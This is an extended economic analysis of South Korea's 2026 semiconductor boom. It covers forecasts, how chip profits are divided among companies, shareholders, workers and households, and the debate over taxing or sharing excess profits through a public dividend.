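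The Bank of Korea and SK Hynix agree partly because they rely on the same evidence. Shin said there were "considerable grounds" for the bank's forecast in the chipmakers' orders, sales and long-term contracts, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*. Part of the upgrade also reflects the chip sector's larger share of the economy. Computers, electronics and optical equipment, the category that includes chips, rose from an average of 7.5% of nominal GDP in 2022–2025 to 20.7% in the first half of 2026, so any growth in the sector now adds more to GDP growth.

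World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, forecasts that worldwide memory revenue will rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $804 billion in 2026 and $1,062 billion in 2027, according to figures reprinted by KDI. The market would still grow by about a third in 2027, after more than tripling in 2026.

The most useful downside scenario comes from a Bank of Korea study, which combined delayed AI investment, weaker financial conditions and more Chinese supply, and compared the result with the bank's main forecast.

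| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices, compared with the main forecast | 15% lower | 51% lower |
| Growth, main forecast | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Growth, combined shock | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Good growth forecasts offer little reassurance to anyone planning to fund a dividend from chip taxes, because the economy can keep growing at a respectable rate while memory prices halve. Real GDP excludes price changes, but profits depend on them. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating costs of 21.3 trillion. If its prices had been 51% lower, with the same volume and costs, its profit would have been about 30 trillion won instead of 83.3 trillion, a fall of 64%.

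That would be far below 2026's profit, but two such quarters would still earn SK Hynix more than it made in all of 2025. Prices fell further in the last two slumps, by about two-thirds. A fall of that size would leave a profit of about 14 trillion won a quarter, between what the company made in the third and fourth quarters of 2025. These estimates are generous because they ignore depreciation on the new factories, but they also leave out any help from the agreed price ranges.

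The Bank of Korea has repeatedly revised its forecasts for this boom upward. In November 2025 it expected the boom to last at least until the end of 2026 and was unsure about 2027. By April 2026 it expected the boom to continue through at least the first half of 2027, according to Financial News' *How Long Will the Unprecedented Semiconductor Boom Last?* (2026). *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"* (임 and 이, 2026) reports that the bank kept this forecast in August and said that what followed would depend on AI demand and how fast chipmakers increased supply. In November 2026 it expected export volumes, prices and profitability to stay high in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea raises growth forecast for 2027 to 4.1%* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026) shows that the bank also raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 1.8% in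 February to 2.1%, then 2.9%, then 4.1%.

Park Su-young's objection in May that no one knows when the boom will end fits this record. Forecasters have so far underestimated the boom, so their mistakes are no reason to predict an early end. But forecasters who didn't foresee its size may not foresee its end either, and forecasting 2030 is much harder than forecasting next year.

### Evidence that would settle the question

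Profits have been as large as the optimists predicted in May, when analysts expected Samsung and SK Hynix to make a combined 569 trillion won or so in 2026. The two companies made 436 trillion in the first nine months, and in November Shin estimated that South Korean chip companies' operating profits would approach 700 trillion for the year. These figures don't show how long the profits will last, since profits also reach records just before a slump, as SK Hynix's did in 2018.

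Better evidence should come as the new factories open and the contracts meet a weaker market.

| Observation | Lasting change more likely if | Ordinary cycle more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Contract prices as M15X, Yongin and competitors' plants increase output | Prices hold while volumes grow | Prices fall faster than volumes grow |
| Long-term agreements when the market price drops below the range | Customers keep buying at the agreed minimum | Customers renegotiate or give up their deposits |
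| Cloud companies' income from AI | It pays for a growing share of data centre spending | Spending depends more and more on borrowing |
| Customers' stocks of memory | Stocks grow in line with use | Stocks pile up while orders stay high |
| Chinese memory makers | They remain in cheaper products | They win large orders for servers |

Some of this evidence may arrive in 2027, but the Bank of Korea expects the larger effect of a combined shock in 2028, and SK Hynix's contracts may not face a real test before then. The most useful figure for judging a permanent dividend would be the two companies' earnings in the worst year of the next slump. If SK Hynix earned 50 trillion won in that year, it would exceed its profit in every year before 2026, and Lee Seung-woo would be right that the cycle continues at a higher level. If it lost money, as it did in 2023, the profits of 2026 would have been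 a very large windfall.

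## Who receives the profits before the government acts

In May, Kim Yong-beom expected the gains to go mainly to shareholders of memory companies, key engineers and people with assets in and around Seoul. Figures from late 2026 support his view about shareholders and chip workers, but the companies have so far kept the largest share of the gains.

### The Bank of Korea's estimate

On 29 November the Bank of Korea estimated that the value added by South Korean companies in 2026 would exceed its trend over the previous ten years by about 576 trillion won. Value added is the value of what a company produces minus the value of the goods and services it buys to produce it, and both wages and profits come out of it. *The Economy Beyond Korea’s Semiconductor Boom* (Maru Kim, 2026) breaks down that excess.

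| | Trillion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Before taxes and dividends** | | |
| Employees' pay | 55 | 10% |
| Companies' gross operating surplus (profit before depreciation) | 520 | 90% |
| **After taxes, dividends and other transfers** | | |
| Companies | 328 | 57% |
| Government | 177 | 31% |
| Households | 41 | 7% |
| Financial institutions and recipients abroad | 30 | 5% |

Both halves of the table divide the same 576 trillion won. Households end up with less than the 55 trillion won of extra pay, presumably because income tax and social insurance take more from them than dividends add. The estimate covers all companies outside finance, not just the chipmakers, and the size of the excess depends on the trend used.

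The household share of 7% is easy to misread because shareholders indirectly own the money that companies keep. Of that 328 trillion won, the bank expects companies to invest 62 trillion this year and save 266 trillion. Shareholders, many of them foreign, may receive those savings later as dividends or through a higher share price. The shares going to investors at home and abroad will therefore eventually be larger than the table suggests.

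Households have probably not received all of their money yet either. The Bank of Korea expects Samsung and SK Hynix to pay about 60 trillion won in bonuses in 2027, roughly five times as much as in 2026, which implies about 12 trillion won this year. That is far less than the 55 trillion won of extra pay, which therefore probably includes bonuses that employees have earned but not yet received.

The bank expects companies to invest more of their savings later. According to 홍 (2026), in *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*, it contrasts this boom with 2015 and 2016, when cheap oil raised companies' profits but a weak world economy gave them little reason to invest. This time the profits come from strong demand. However, chipmakers hold much of the money, so investment will depend on the chip market that produced the profits.

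Listed companies' profits are even more concentrated. Their combined operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 rose 473.4 trillion won from a year earlier, and Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for 384.1 trillion won of the increase, or 81%, according to *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (홍, 2026).

Chips' share of South Korea's exports has probably doubled since 2025, when it was 24.4%. *'견조한 성장세' 그린북 직후 산업활동…기저효과만으론 입증안돼, 11월 지표 관건* (김, 2026) reports that in the first 20 days of November 2026, chip exports were 294.4% higher than a year before and total exports were 101.5% higher. If chips were also about a quarter of exports in November 2025, they are now nearly half. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of these chips.

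The two companies also made up a little under half of the main stock market's value at their record prices on the morning of 12 May, when Samsung's ordinary shares were worth about 1,700 trillion won and SK Hynix's nearly 1,400 trillion. That proportion is a rough estimate based on the market's value at the end of 2025 and the rise in the index since then.

### Shareholders

SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, including at least 30 trillion in cash dividends and at least 60 trillion in buybacks, according to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). In a buyback, a company buys its own shares on the market and cancels them. Shareholders who sell get cash, and the rest own a larger part of the company. If a company cancels 5% of its shares, an investor who held 20% and sold nothing then holds about 21%.

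In October SK Hynix's board approved a third-quarter dividend of 14 trillion won, or 20,000 won a share. Half of the dividend comes from the company's gains from Kioxia rather than from earnings on its own chips. The board also approved 20 trillion won of buybacks. SK Hynix will cancel half of the repurchased shares and use the rest to pay employees. It does not count the employees' half in its total for shareholders.

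Samsung declared a cash dividend of 30 trillion won for the same quarter, or 4,601 won a share. It estimates that it will return a total of 90–110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, and its board will decide in late January 2027 how to pay out the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). Together, Samsung and SK Hynix could return around 200 trillion won for the year.

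The table divides the two third-quarter dividends by approximate holdings of ordinary shares in 2025.

| Owner | Share of Samsung | Part of 30 trillion won | Share of SK Hynix | Part of 14 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | about 50% | 15 | about 55% | 8 |
| Founding family and affiliates (Samsung), parent company SK Square (SK Hynix) | about 20% | 6 | about 20% | 3 |
| National Pension Service | 7–8% | 2 | 7–8% | 1 |
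| Other South Korean investors | the rest | 7 | the rest | 2 |

These figures are estimates because holdings have changed during the boom and SK Hynix planned a share listing in New York. The table also omits Samsung's preferred shares, most of which foreigners own. Still, more than half of the money evidently goes abroad. Few of the payments in the second row go to individuals, because companies such as Samsung Life Insurance hold most of Samsung's affiliated shares, and SK Square is a listed investment company with its own shareholders.

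Samsung had about five million small shareholders in mid-2025, so its dividends reach a large part of the public, though most of them receive modest amounts. Someone with 100 shares, worth 29 million won at May's record share price, receives 460,100 won before tax for the third quarter.

In October, a week before the two companies declared these dividends, the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean households would receive about 11 trillion won from the larger payouts starting in the fourth quarter. That would be about 210,000 won per person if it were spread equally over the population. But high-income households own most of the shares, although ownership has broadened a little, according to *삼전닉스 성과급 60조⋯"100만원 늘때 소비 11만원 증가"* (홍, 2026).

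Rising share prices have done little for people who don't own shares, because shareholders spend so little of their gains. For every 10,000 won that their shares rise in value, South Korean households spend an extra 130 won, according to a Bank of Korea study reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Households Spend Only 130 Won for Every 10,000 Won Earned*. Households in the United States and Europe spend 300 to 400 won. The study's explanations include the concentration of shares among wealthy households and a belief that gains are temporary.

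That belief was reasonable in 2026. Share prices fell heavily after mid-June, so anyone who bought near the peak could have lost money during the most profitable quarter in both companies' history. The bank estimates that households as a whole lost money on their shares in the third quarter.

The pension fund is the best counterexample to Kim's claim that the gains go mainly to people who already own assets. The National Pension Service invests the contributions of most South Korean workers, including people who have never bought a share. At the May record, its 7–8% stake in the two companies was worth more than 200 trillion won. People can't spend these gains now, and the gains don't automatically raise anyone's pension, because the law sets pensions by earnings and years of contributions. But they help the fund last longer, which mainly benefits younger workers, who would otherwise face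 higher contributions or smaller pensions.

### Employees and their bonuses

Under a wage agreement of September 2025, SK Hynix puts 10% of each year's operating profit into a bonus pool for its employees. It pays out 80% of the pool after the year ends and 10% in each of the next two years. The agreement also abolished a cap on bonuses, so the pool grows in step with profit. The 2025 pool was 4.7 trillion won, from an operating profit of 47 trillion won. The first nine months of 2026 added about 18 trillion won to the 2026 pool.

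Samsung's bonus scheme had capped its main annual payment at half of a worker's salary, which left its chip workers far behind those at SK Hynix. Its largest union demanded 15% of operating profit and threatened to strike. Analysts in May were forecasting an operating profit of 330 trillion won, which made the demand worth about 50 trillion won. They settled that month. Samsung followed SK Hynix in agreeing to bonuses of hundreds of millions of won per worker, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*.

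The Bank of Korea estimates that the bonuses for 2026, payable in 2027, will average 570 million won per employee at SK Hynix and 510 million in Samsung's chip division. The average South Korean household would need more than seven years to earn 510 million won. Jung (2026), in *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them*, reports bonuses of up to 600 million won for some Samsung employees.

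By these averages, SK Hynix's roughly 35,000 employees would receive about 20 trillion of the 60 trillion won, leaving 40 trillion for Samsung's. The 15% of operating profit that Samsung's union demanded would be about 54 trillion won for the year if the company's fourth quarter is as good as its third, so the union appears to have won most of what it wanted.

A large part of Samsung's workforce also appears to get little. At 510 million won each, 40 trillion won pays about 78,000 people. The two companies employ 165,000, so around 50,000 employees, mostly in Samsung's phone, television and appliance businesses, appear to get almost none of the 60 trillion won. Workers in weaker parts of the chip division, such as foundry, do much better if they get close to the average.

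Around 113,000 people, about 0.4% of everyone in work, would therefore share the 60 trillion won. Kim's phrase "key engineers" was too narrow, since ordinary employees also receive the bonuses, but the group is still very small. The two companies' combined revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.2 times what it had been three years earlier, while their workforce had grown by only 6%. Average pay rose by 97.3% at SK Hynix and by 23.5% at Samsung over the same period.

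Other people gain when these workers spend their bonuses. The Bank of Korea found that spending rose by up to 4% more in Icheon, Hwaseong and Cheongju, where many chip workers live, than in other places. The additional spending should reach 1.7 trillion won over 2025 and 2026, according to *삼전닉스 성과급이 소비 살렸다…올해까지 1.7조 효과* (홍, 2026). Most of it went on expensive goods such as cars, furniture and home appliances, and the bank estimates that it raised GDP by only 0.03% in 2026. The effect should grow to 0.08% to 0.12% in 2027.

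As bonuses grew, the share of after-tax bonuses that chip workers spent fell from an estimated 27% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to the same study. For 2027, the bank expects about 11 won of spending from every 100 won of bonus. If that 100 won is before tax, the after-tax rate may be similar, because bonuses this large are subject to high income tax rates.

Some of the money goes into housing, as Kim feared. Spending rose less in Icheon than in Cheongju, and the bank links this to Icheon chip workers buying homes in the southern part of the Seoul region. A bank official expects most of the 2027 bonuses to go into savings and some into property.

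In the Bank of Korea's forecasts for 2027, money raises consumption more when it goes to people who need it sooner. The bank expects the 60 trillion won of bonuses to add 0.1–0.15 percentage points to the growth of private consumption. It expects about 20 trillion won of additional government payments to pensioners, families with children and poor households to add 0.2–0.25 points.

Large bonuses can also slightly raise prices for everyone else. The Bank of Korea calculated in June that if more companies paid them, pressure for higher wages would spread and could raise consumer price inflation by 0.05 percentage points (Choi, 2026, *BOK Warns Big Bonuses at Samsung, SK Hynix Could Drive Up Inflation*).

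### Suppliers and subcontractors

Suppliers gain less from chip exports than from South Korea's other main exports. Every 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added at other South Korean companies, compared with an average of 34.0 won for the country's five main export industries. Higher prices explain part of the gap, since a chipmaker buys no more from its suppliers when the same chips sell for twice as much.

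The chipmakers have also been buying more from abroad. South Korean products fell from 54.5% of the chip industry's purchased inputs in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. For chips that go into other chip products, the domestic share fell from 36.7% to 13.4%. A Bank of Korea researcher contrasts this with Taiwan, whose strong companies in chip design, foundry, packaging and testing can supply more of what it needs.

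For the same reasons, the chip industry creates few jobs. It accounts for 64.9% of the value added from AI-related exports but only 16.6% of the jobs. New factories should add jobs in construction and in the plants, and the bank expects the effect on employment to grow.

Subcontracted workers, such as cleaners and building maintenance staff, work for other companies and have no claim on the bonus pools. Jung writes that subcontractors, irregular workers and local communities have seen little direct benefit. Kwon Soon-won, who heads the commission that sets the minimum wage, said that cleaning and maintenance workers at partner firms had "also contributed to the performance". The labour ministry had raised the idea of sharing the gains more widely, but in July it had no rules to propose.

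### Samsung's phones and other buyers of memory

Some businesses lose directly from the boom because they have to buy memory. Samsung's phone and network division made a profit of 2.8 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, 35% less than a year earlier, although its sales rose by 3.6%. In South Korea, the Galaxy S26 phones sold 29% more in their first three weeks than the previous model, but more expensive memory cancelled out the gain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chipflation Impact* (2026). In the third quarter, Samsung's entire consumer products business lost 0.8 trillion won.

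Higher memory prices hardly hurt Samsung's shareholders, because the extra money its phone division pays for Samsung memory goes to its chip division. Workers in the phone division do lose out if their bonuses depend on that division's profit. Phone and computer makers that don't produce memory have no chip profits to offset the higher prices, so they either accept a smaller profit or charge their customers more. South Korean households therefore pay part of the cost of the boom when they replace a phone or laptop, though foreign buyers pay most of it.

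### Household incomes in late 2026

Household income, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, its first fall in two and a half years. In early December Kim Bo-kyoung cited this figure, weak retail sales and falling youth employment as background to the K-Bonus proposal, though the chip boom contributed little to any of the three.

| Monthly average, third quarter 2026 | All households | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
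|---|---|---|---|
| Income, million won | 5.48 | 1.28 | 11.75 |
| Change from a year earlier | +0.8% | −2.7% | +1.4% |
| Earnings from employment, million won | 3.49 | 0.25 | 8.33 |
| Change from a year earlier | +3.6% | −9.2% | +4.9% |

Most of the fall came from the end of a government programme. In the third quarter of 2025, the government had given each person consumption coupons worth a total of 100,000 to 500,000 won. Without them, public transfers to households fell by 15.4% (김, 2026, *GDP 3.4% 성장에도 가계 실질소득 2년반 만에 감소…하위 20% 근로소득 9.2%↓*). Inflation was 2.9% (김, 2026, *가구당 월평균 소득 548만원…13분기 연속 증가*). If transfers of all kinds had stayed at their 2025 level, household income would have risen by about 2.2% and real income would have fallen by only about 0.6%. The K-Bonus is meant to make up for this lost income, so it would partly replace one payment to the whole population with another.

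The growing gap in earnings is more troubling because it is unrelated to coupons. Earnings fell only in the poorest fifth of households. Chip bonuses probably don't explain the gap, since most of the bonuses for 2026 are not due until 2027, and even then far too few people will receive them to account for the whole top fifth. Job losses are a more likely cause of the fall in the poorest fifth. In October there were 107,000 fewer temporary workers and 53,000 fewer day labourers than a year before. The poorest tenth of households had 8.2% less to spend or save in the third quarter, the largest fall in over five years, according to 이데일리's *소득 하위 10% ‘쓸 수 있는 돈’ 8.2% 줄어* (2026).

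Disposable income also fell by 0.8% in households headed by a regular employee, even though their income rose by 1.7%, because taxes, interest and other unavoidable payments rose by 10.4%, according to Lee (2026), in *Disposable income for households with regular workers in Q3 posts 1st drop*. The timing of Chuseok, the autumn holiday, may account for some of this. It fell in September in 2026 and in October in 2025, and money that households gave to other households rose by 30%.

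The boom may have hurt people who gain nothing from it, most clearly by raising their interest payments. The Bank of Korea raised its benchmark rate in July, August and November, to 3.25%. According to a Herald Business editorial cited in Xinhua's *S. Korea's semiconductor boom masks consumption slump amid rate hikes, stock rout* (2026), average household interest payments reached a record in the third quarter. A central bank has more reason to raise rates when exports are growing quickly, so a shopkeeper with a loan may be paying more partly because of the chip boom. But inflation mattered too, and KDI (2026) lists high oil prices among the burdens on households. No one knows how much lower rates would have been without the boom.

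### Shops, youth jobs and the won

Retail sales fell by 4.2% in October from September, the steepest monthly drop since July 2020. The statistics office attributes the drop largely to the comparison with September, when Chuseok shopping raised sales by 3.5%. It also attributes weak sales in the second half of the year to falling share prices and the absence of coupons, according to 김 (2026), in *10월 생산·소비·투자 '트리플 감소'…"9월 반도체·車 급증 기저효과"*.

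The holiday can't fully explain the drop in sales, because October sales were also 2.6% below July. Average sales for September and October, a measure that removes most of the effect of the holiday's date, were still 1.6% lower than a year earlier. Falling share prices are the part of the explanation most closely related to chips. The Bank of Korea found that spending fell in department stores and on leisure, where people react most to the stock market. A fall in chipmakers' share prices could therefore reduce spending while their profits were still rising.

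Youth employment was falling long before memory prices rose sharply. In October 2026, 196,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 were in work than a year earlier, the 48th monthly fall in a row, according to *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소* (김, 2026). The falls began in late 2022, during the last memory slump. The number of young people also fell by 141,000 over the year, which would have cut youth employment by about 63,000, a third of the actual fall, even if the employment rate had not changed.

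The rest reflects a drop in the employment rate from 44.6% to 42.9%. Across all ages, hotels and restaurants lost 137,000 jobs, construction lost 42,000, and manufacturing lost 7,000. Chipmakers are making record profits without creating many jobs for young people, but these figures don't suggest that they are destroying those jobs.

The stronger won has spread some of the gain to everyone, an effect Kim mentioned in May, when the currency was still weak. The dollar peaked at more than 1,480 won in the first half of 2026 and had fallen to around 1,350 in September, 8% below the first-half average. Heavy chip exports probably helped strengthen the won, since exporters exchange some of the dollars they earn for won. A stronger won makes imports cheaper, which matters most to poor households because they spend a larger share of their income. The Bank of Korea estimates that a 10% fall in the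 dollar raises households' purchasing power by about 0.35%, so an 8% fall is worth roughly 0.3%, or about 15,000 won a month to a household on the average income.

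## What counts as excess profit and who has a claim to it

The companies, their shareholders and their employees have most of the money from the chip boom. Anyone who wants to give others a share has to say how much of the profit is excess and why they should receive it. A chip industry official told Jung in July that no one could explain how much profit is normal or who gets to set the standard. A labour ministry spokeswoman said the ministry did not intend to decide this in advance.

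### Where normal profit ends

The simplest baseline for excess profit is what the company earned in the past. Jung Heung-jun, a labour expert at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, observed that officials were calling profits excess when they far exceeded a company's previous earnings. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Oil, gas, coal and refining companies had to pay at least 33% of taxable profit above 120% of their 2018–2021 average. A 2023 bill by Democratic Party lawmakers, which never passed, used the same 120% threshold for South Korean banks and would have charged them up to 40% of their net interest income above it.

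Economists are more likely to start from the return on capital. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so a normal profit is one just large enough to persuade them to build a chip factory despite the risk. This baseline makes the most sense in theory, but people can dispute both the value of the capital and the return investors need from a business with such deep slumps.

A government can also compare profits with what it expected when it drew up the budget. This shows how much unplanned money the treasury has, but it is a poor test of whether a company earned too much, because the excess disappears once forecasts rise to match profits.

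Many people who object to windfalls probably accept that a company should profit from a better chip, but see less merit in a higher price for the same chip during a shortage. The United States tried something similar in 1980 with a tax on the difference between the selling price of crude oil and a base price set by law. Oil prices then fell, and the tax raised about $80 billion by 1988 instead of the $393 billion forecast.

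The table applies these baselines to SK Hynix, which made about 182 trillion won of operating profit in the first nine months of 2026 and would make about 265 trillion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

| Baseline | Normal profit, trillion won | Excess in 2026, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule: 120% of the average for the previous four years | 21 | 244 |
| 15% return on 150 trillion won of capital (both assumed) | 23 | 242 |
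| Four quarters like the third of 2025, before the steepest price rises | 46 | 219 |
| Analysts' forecast of May 2026, in place of a budget forecast | 239 | 26 |

At the EU's minimum rate of 33%, SK Hynix would owe about 81 trillion won under the four-year average and 9 trillion under the May forecast. These figures are only illustrative, because Kim Yong-beom proposed no such levy and the EU designed its rule for energy companies' taxable profits.

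The baselines that use past profits or a normal return give similar answers because SK Hynix's 2026 profit is so far above anything it had earned before. They would be much harder to defend in an ordinary recovery. In 2024 SK Hynix made 23.5 trillion won after losing about 8 trillion the year before. That loss pulled its 2020–2023 average down to only about 4 trillion, so the EU formula would have classed nearly four-fifths of the 2024 profit as excess.

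The scarcity baseline has a different weakness. Little of the price rise came from better chips, but SK Hynix could sell at those prices only because it had built factories before the shortage, partly in years when prices were low. Some of the scarcity profit is therefore a return on that early investment, and accountants can't measure exactly how much.

Jung Heung-jun also pointed out that South Korea has not settled whether excess profit should be calculated from operating profit or net profit. SK Hynix's net profit includes large gains on its stake in Kioxia. Those gains may be the purest windfall in its accounts, but South Korean farmers, suppliers and taxpayers did very little to produce them.

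### What the public put in

Kim Yong-beom's premise that the whole population built the industrial base over half a century is easier to assess with particular sums attached.

| Public support | Sum |
|---|---|
| Joint research on an early DRAM chip, 1986–1989 | About $110 million, more than half from the state |
| Rescue of Hynix by its creditors, 2001–2002 | About 5 trillion won of debt exchanged for shares, plus about 0.65 trillion in new loans |
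| Tax credit for large companies' chip equipment | 15% of spending from 2023, 20% from 2025 |
| Water supply for the Yongin chip complexes | About 2.2 trillion won, around two-thirds from the state water company |
| Underground power lines for Yongin and Pyeongtaek | About 1.8 trillion won, with the state to pay 70% of the companies' share |
| Special account under the Semiconductor Special Act | About 2 trillion won, according to KDI |

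The research project brought Samsung together with the chip businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG), which later merged to form Hynix. Samsung and what is now SK Hynix therefore both benefited from public research while trying to catch up with Japan.

One argument for a public claim on SK Hynix's profit rests on the company's earlier rescue. Memory prices collapsed in 2001, and Hynix could not pay its debts. Its creditors, several of them state-owned banks, took shares in place of loans and kept the company running. In 2002 Hynix's board turned down a sale of the memory business to Micron, an American company. Without the rescue, much of SK Hynix's present profit might be going to Micron, or the factories might have closed. On this view, the public took a risk that private investors refused and deserves more than its money back.

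However, the creditors got most of Hynix in return, and they sold their shares over the following years. In 2012, SK Telecom paid about 3.4 trillion won for a controlling 21% stake, part of it newly issued shares. At May's record share price, a fifth of SK Hynix was worth nearly 280 trillion won. The public might have had an enormous stake in this boom if state-owned creditors had kept their shares, but they chose to sell. The Hynix rescue also gives nobody a claim on Samsung.

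South Korea's past legal arguments make it harder to call the Hynix rescue a public investment. The United States, the EU and Japan put duties on Hynix's chips because they considered the rescue a state subsidy, and the American duty was 44%. South Korea fought these duties at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the banks had made their own commercial decisions.

Tax credits are a better argument for a public claim on the profits, because the companies still receive them during the boom and the state gets no shares in return. SK Hynix spent 27.5 trillion won on plant and equipment in 2025. A 20% credit on all of it would be worth 5.5 trillion won, though the actual credit is smaller because buildings do not qualify. Critics can reasonably question whether a company with an 80% operating margin needs help buying equipment.

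### Farmers, suppliers and their workers

Farmers base their claim on what they lost in South Korea's trade deals. In 2011 government research institutes estimated that the deal with the United States would reduce farm output by about 12 trillion won over 15 years. The Democratic lawmaker Moon Geum-joo said the chip boom was "built on the sacrifices" of farmers and fishermen (Nam, 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge*). Compensation seems fair if a country makes one group poorer so that another can grow richer, and this claim does not depend on how excess profit is defined.

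The chip industry is an odd choice to pay it, though, because most large economies had abolished tariffs on semiconductors by about 2000 under the Information Technology Agreement, a separate deal among members of the World Trade Organization. South Korea's later trade deals helped its carmakers far more. They may also have helped Samsung sell televisions and appliances, but those businesses made almost no profit in 2026.

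Suppliers and their workers claim a share of the profits because they helped produce them. Lee Jong-sun of the Korea Labor and Employment Education Institute argues that big firms' excess profits are "built on the sweat and labor" of subcontractors' workers (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). Lee wants suppliers to be able to afford higher wages. A subcontractor's cleaner in a chip factory may do much the same job as a cleaner employed by the chipmaker, but only the chipmaker's employee gets a bonus. A memory maker can also press its suppliers for lower prices in a slump, when they have few other large customers.

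The industry official who spoke to Jung asked how anyone could divide the credit among suppliers. A maker of key components contributes to a chip, but a company that sells office furniture to the chipmaker is also a supplier. Suppliers also did not cause the price rises behind the record profits. A supplier that delivered the same gases in 2025 and 2026 has a good claim to a fair price in both years, but a much weaker claim to a share of the extra profit from the shortage.

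South Korea had this argument in 2011, when Chung Un-chan, a former prime minister who headed a commission on relations between large and small firms, proposed that large companies share profit above their own annual targets with suppliers. Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, replied that he had never come across the idea when he studied economics. A company's profit target is an even weaker baseline than its past average, because the company can raise the target.

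### The companies' reply and the answers to it

The companies and the opposition say that shareholders should keep the gains because they took the losses. No farmer or subcontractor had to cover SK Hynix's losses in 2023. But at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned back its 2023 operating loss in about nine days, so that loss cannot justify the whole profit. Looking only at the companies that survived, however, understates the risk of investing in memory chips. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, and investors had to allow for that outcome. The public also bears part of the losses, since a company can deduct them from taxable profit in later years.

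Their point about tax is stronger. Companies pay tax on their profits, which funds schools, roads and research. Jung reports that the government expects Samsung and SK Hynix to pay around 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025. That is many times the total support in the table above. Someone who took a risk on a company can still expect more than their money back, but corporate tax already works a little like a shareholding because it rises with profit. The extra revenue looks like a large return on the public's investment. This favours Kim Yong-beom's version of the dividend, which spends tax revenue, over a new levy.

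Park Su-young of the People Power Party asked in May what money the companies would have left for future investment if unions and citizens took their profits, Financial News reported. By the end of June, Samsung and SK had committed a combined 4,755 trillion won to chip and AI infrastructure, almost seven times the roughly 700 trillion won that South Korea's chip companies are expected to earn in 2026. Even at 300 trillion won a year, they would need about 16 years to spend it. An industry official told Nam that calls to share excess profits could weaken the incentive to invest.

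A pledge this large does not show that the companies are short of money now. They can still afford very large payouts to shareholders and employees, and cleanrooms take years to build regardless of how much cash a company has. The companies can also slow their spending if prices fall. New plants will need more public power and water, which increases the companies' need for funds but also strengthens the public's claim to the profits.

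A levy's effect on incentives to invest is a more serious problem than the cash it takes from companies. A one-off levy on past profits cannot change the decision to build existing factories. But if investors expect the state to keep taxing windfalls without sharing losses, they will want a higher return before they fund new factories. Britain tried to limit this effect in its 2022 levy on oil and gas producers by initially giving companies tax relief of 91 pence for each pound they invested. The levy applied to all profits from British oil and gas production, so it needed no definition of excess profit.

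At a press conference on 8 June, President Lee Jae Myung accepted that workers, investors and taxpayers had all contributed to the excess gains. But he also warned that "companies will flee Korea" if it were the only country to make them share profits with the public, and he wanted an international discussion (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*). Companies can't move existing chip factories, but Samsung also builds them in Texas and could build its next one there.

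Other critics ask why the country should single out chips when oil refiners have had windfalls too. The EU did charge refiners, so this is a much better argument for a rule that covers every industry than for having no rule. But EU governments were to use the money largely to help the European households and businesses that had paid the high energy prices. South Korea lacks that justification because most of the buyers who paid high memory prices are abroad.

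### Sharing outside the tax system

In the weeks after Kim Yong-beom's post, Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon, a former leader of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, widened the debate beyond tax revenue. Samsung had just settled its bonus dispute, and he wanted unions, employers and the government to discuss how subcontractors could benefit from the boom. By 28 May he was denying that he meant to seize profits, writing that the government had neither the power nor the intention to interfere by force in companies' legitimate profits, according to Electronic Times' *김영훈 노동부 장관 “대기업 이윤 강제분배 아냐, 해법은 사회적 대화”* (2026).

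Kim Young-hoon wanted to use the gains of the strongest companies to raise pay elsewhere, an idea he called "social solidarity wages", a term he took from the Nordic countries. Sweden's policy was quite different. From the 1950s, Swedish unions bargained nationally for equal pay for the same work, whether or not the employer was profitable. Weak companies had to improve or close, while highly profitable ones often paid less than they could afford and so kept more excess profit. Kim Young-hoon's idea would also be difficult to carry out in South Korea, where most unions bargain company by company. In the Edaily column *What the Debate on Excess Profits Is Missing*, Lee (2026) called the Swedish experiment a failure that did not suit South Korea. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, told Jung that current law does not allow a third party to decide what a company's workers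 should get.

On 10 June, two days after the president urged caution, Kim Young-hoon told the International Labour Organization's conference in Geneva that workers in every country should gain from AI, not just a handful of nations and firms. His claim was broader than Kim Yong-beom's, though the proposals that followed at home also dealt only with South Koreans. The president was less cautious in an interview with The Economist, saying that using some of the excess profits for a form of basic income could be a very useful option.

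Some speakers outside the government wanted to go much further. At a forum on 25 June, Oh Jun-ho, a former chairman of the small Basic Income Party, proposed putting 100 trillion won a year of additional tax revenue and other chip gains into a national fund. Oh later wrote that the profits themselves contained a "common share" belonging to the public. Other speakers, Oh wrote, had suggested public shareholdings or higher corporate taxes on the largest companies. On 1 July a rumour spread that the government had ordered Samsung and SK Hynix to tear up their wage agreements and share profits. Both companies and the government denied it, Nam reports.

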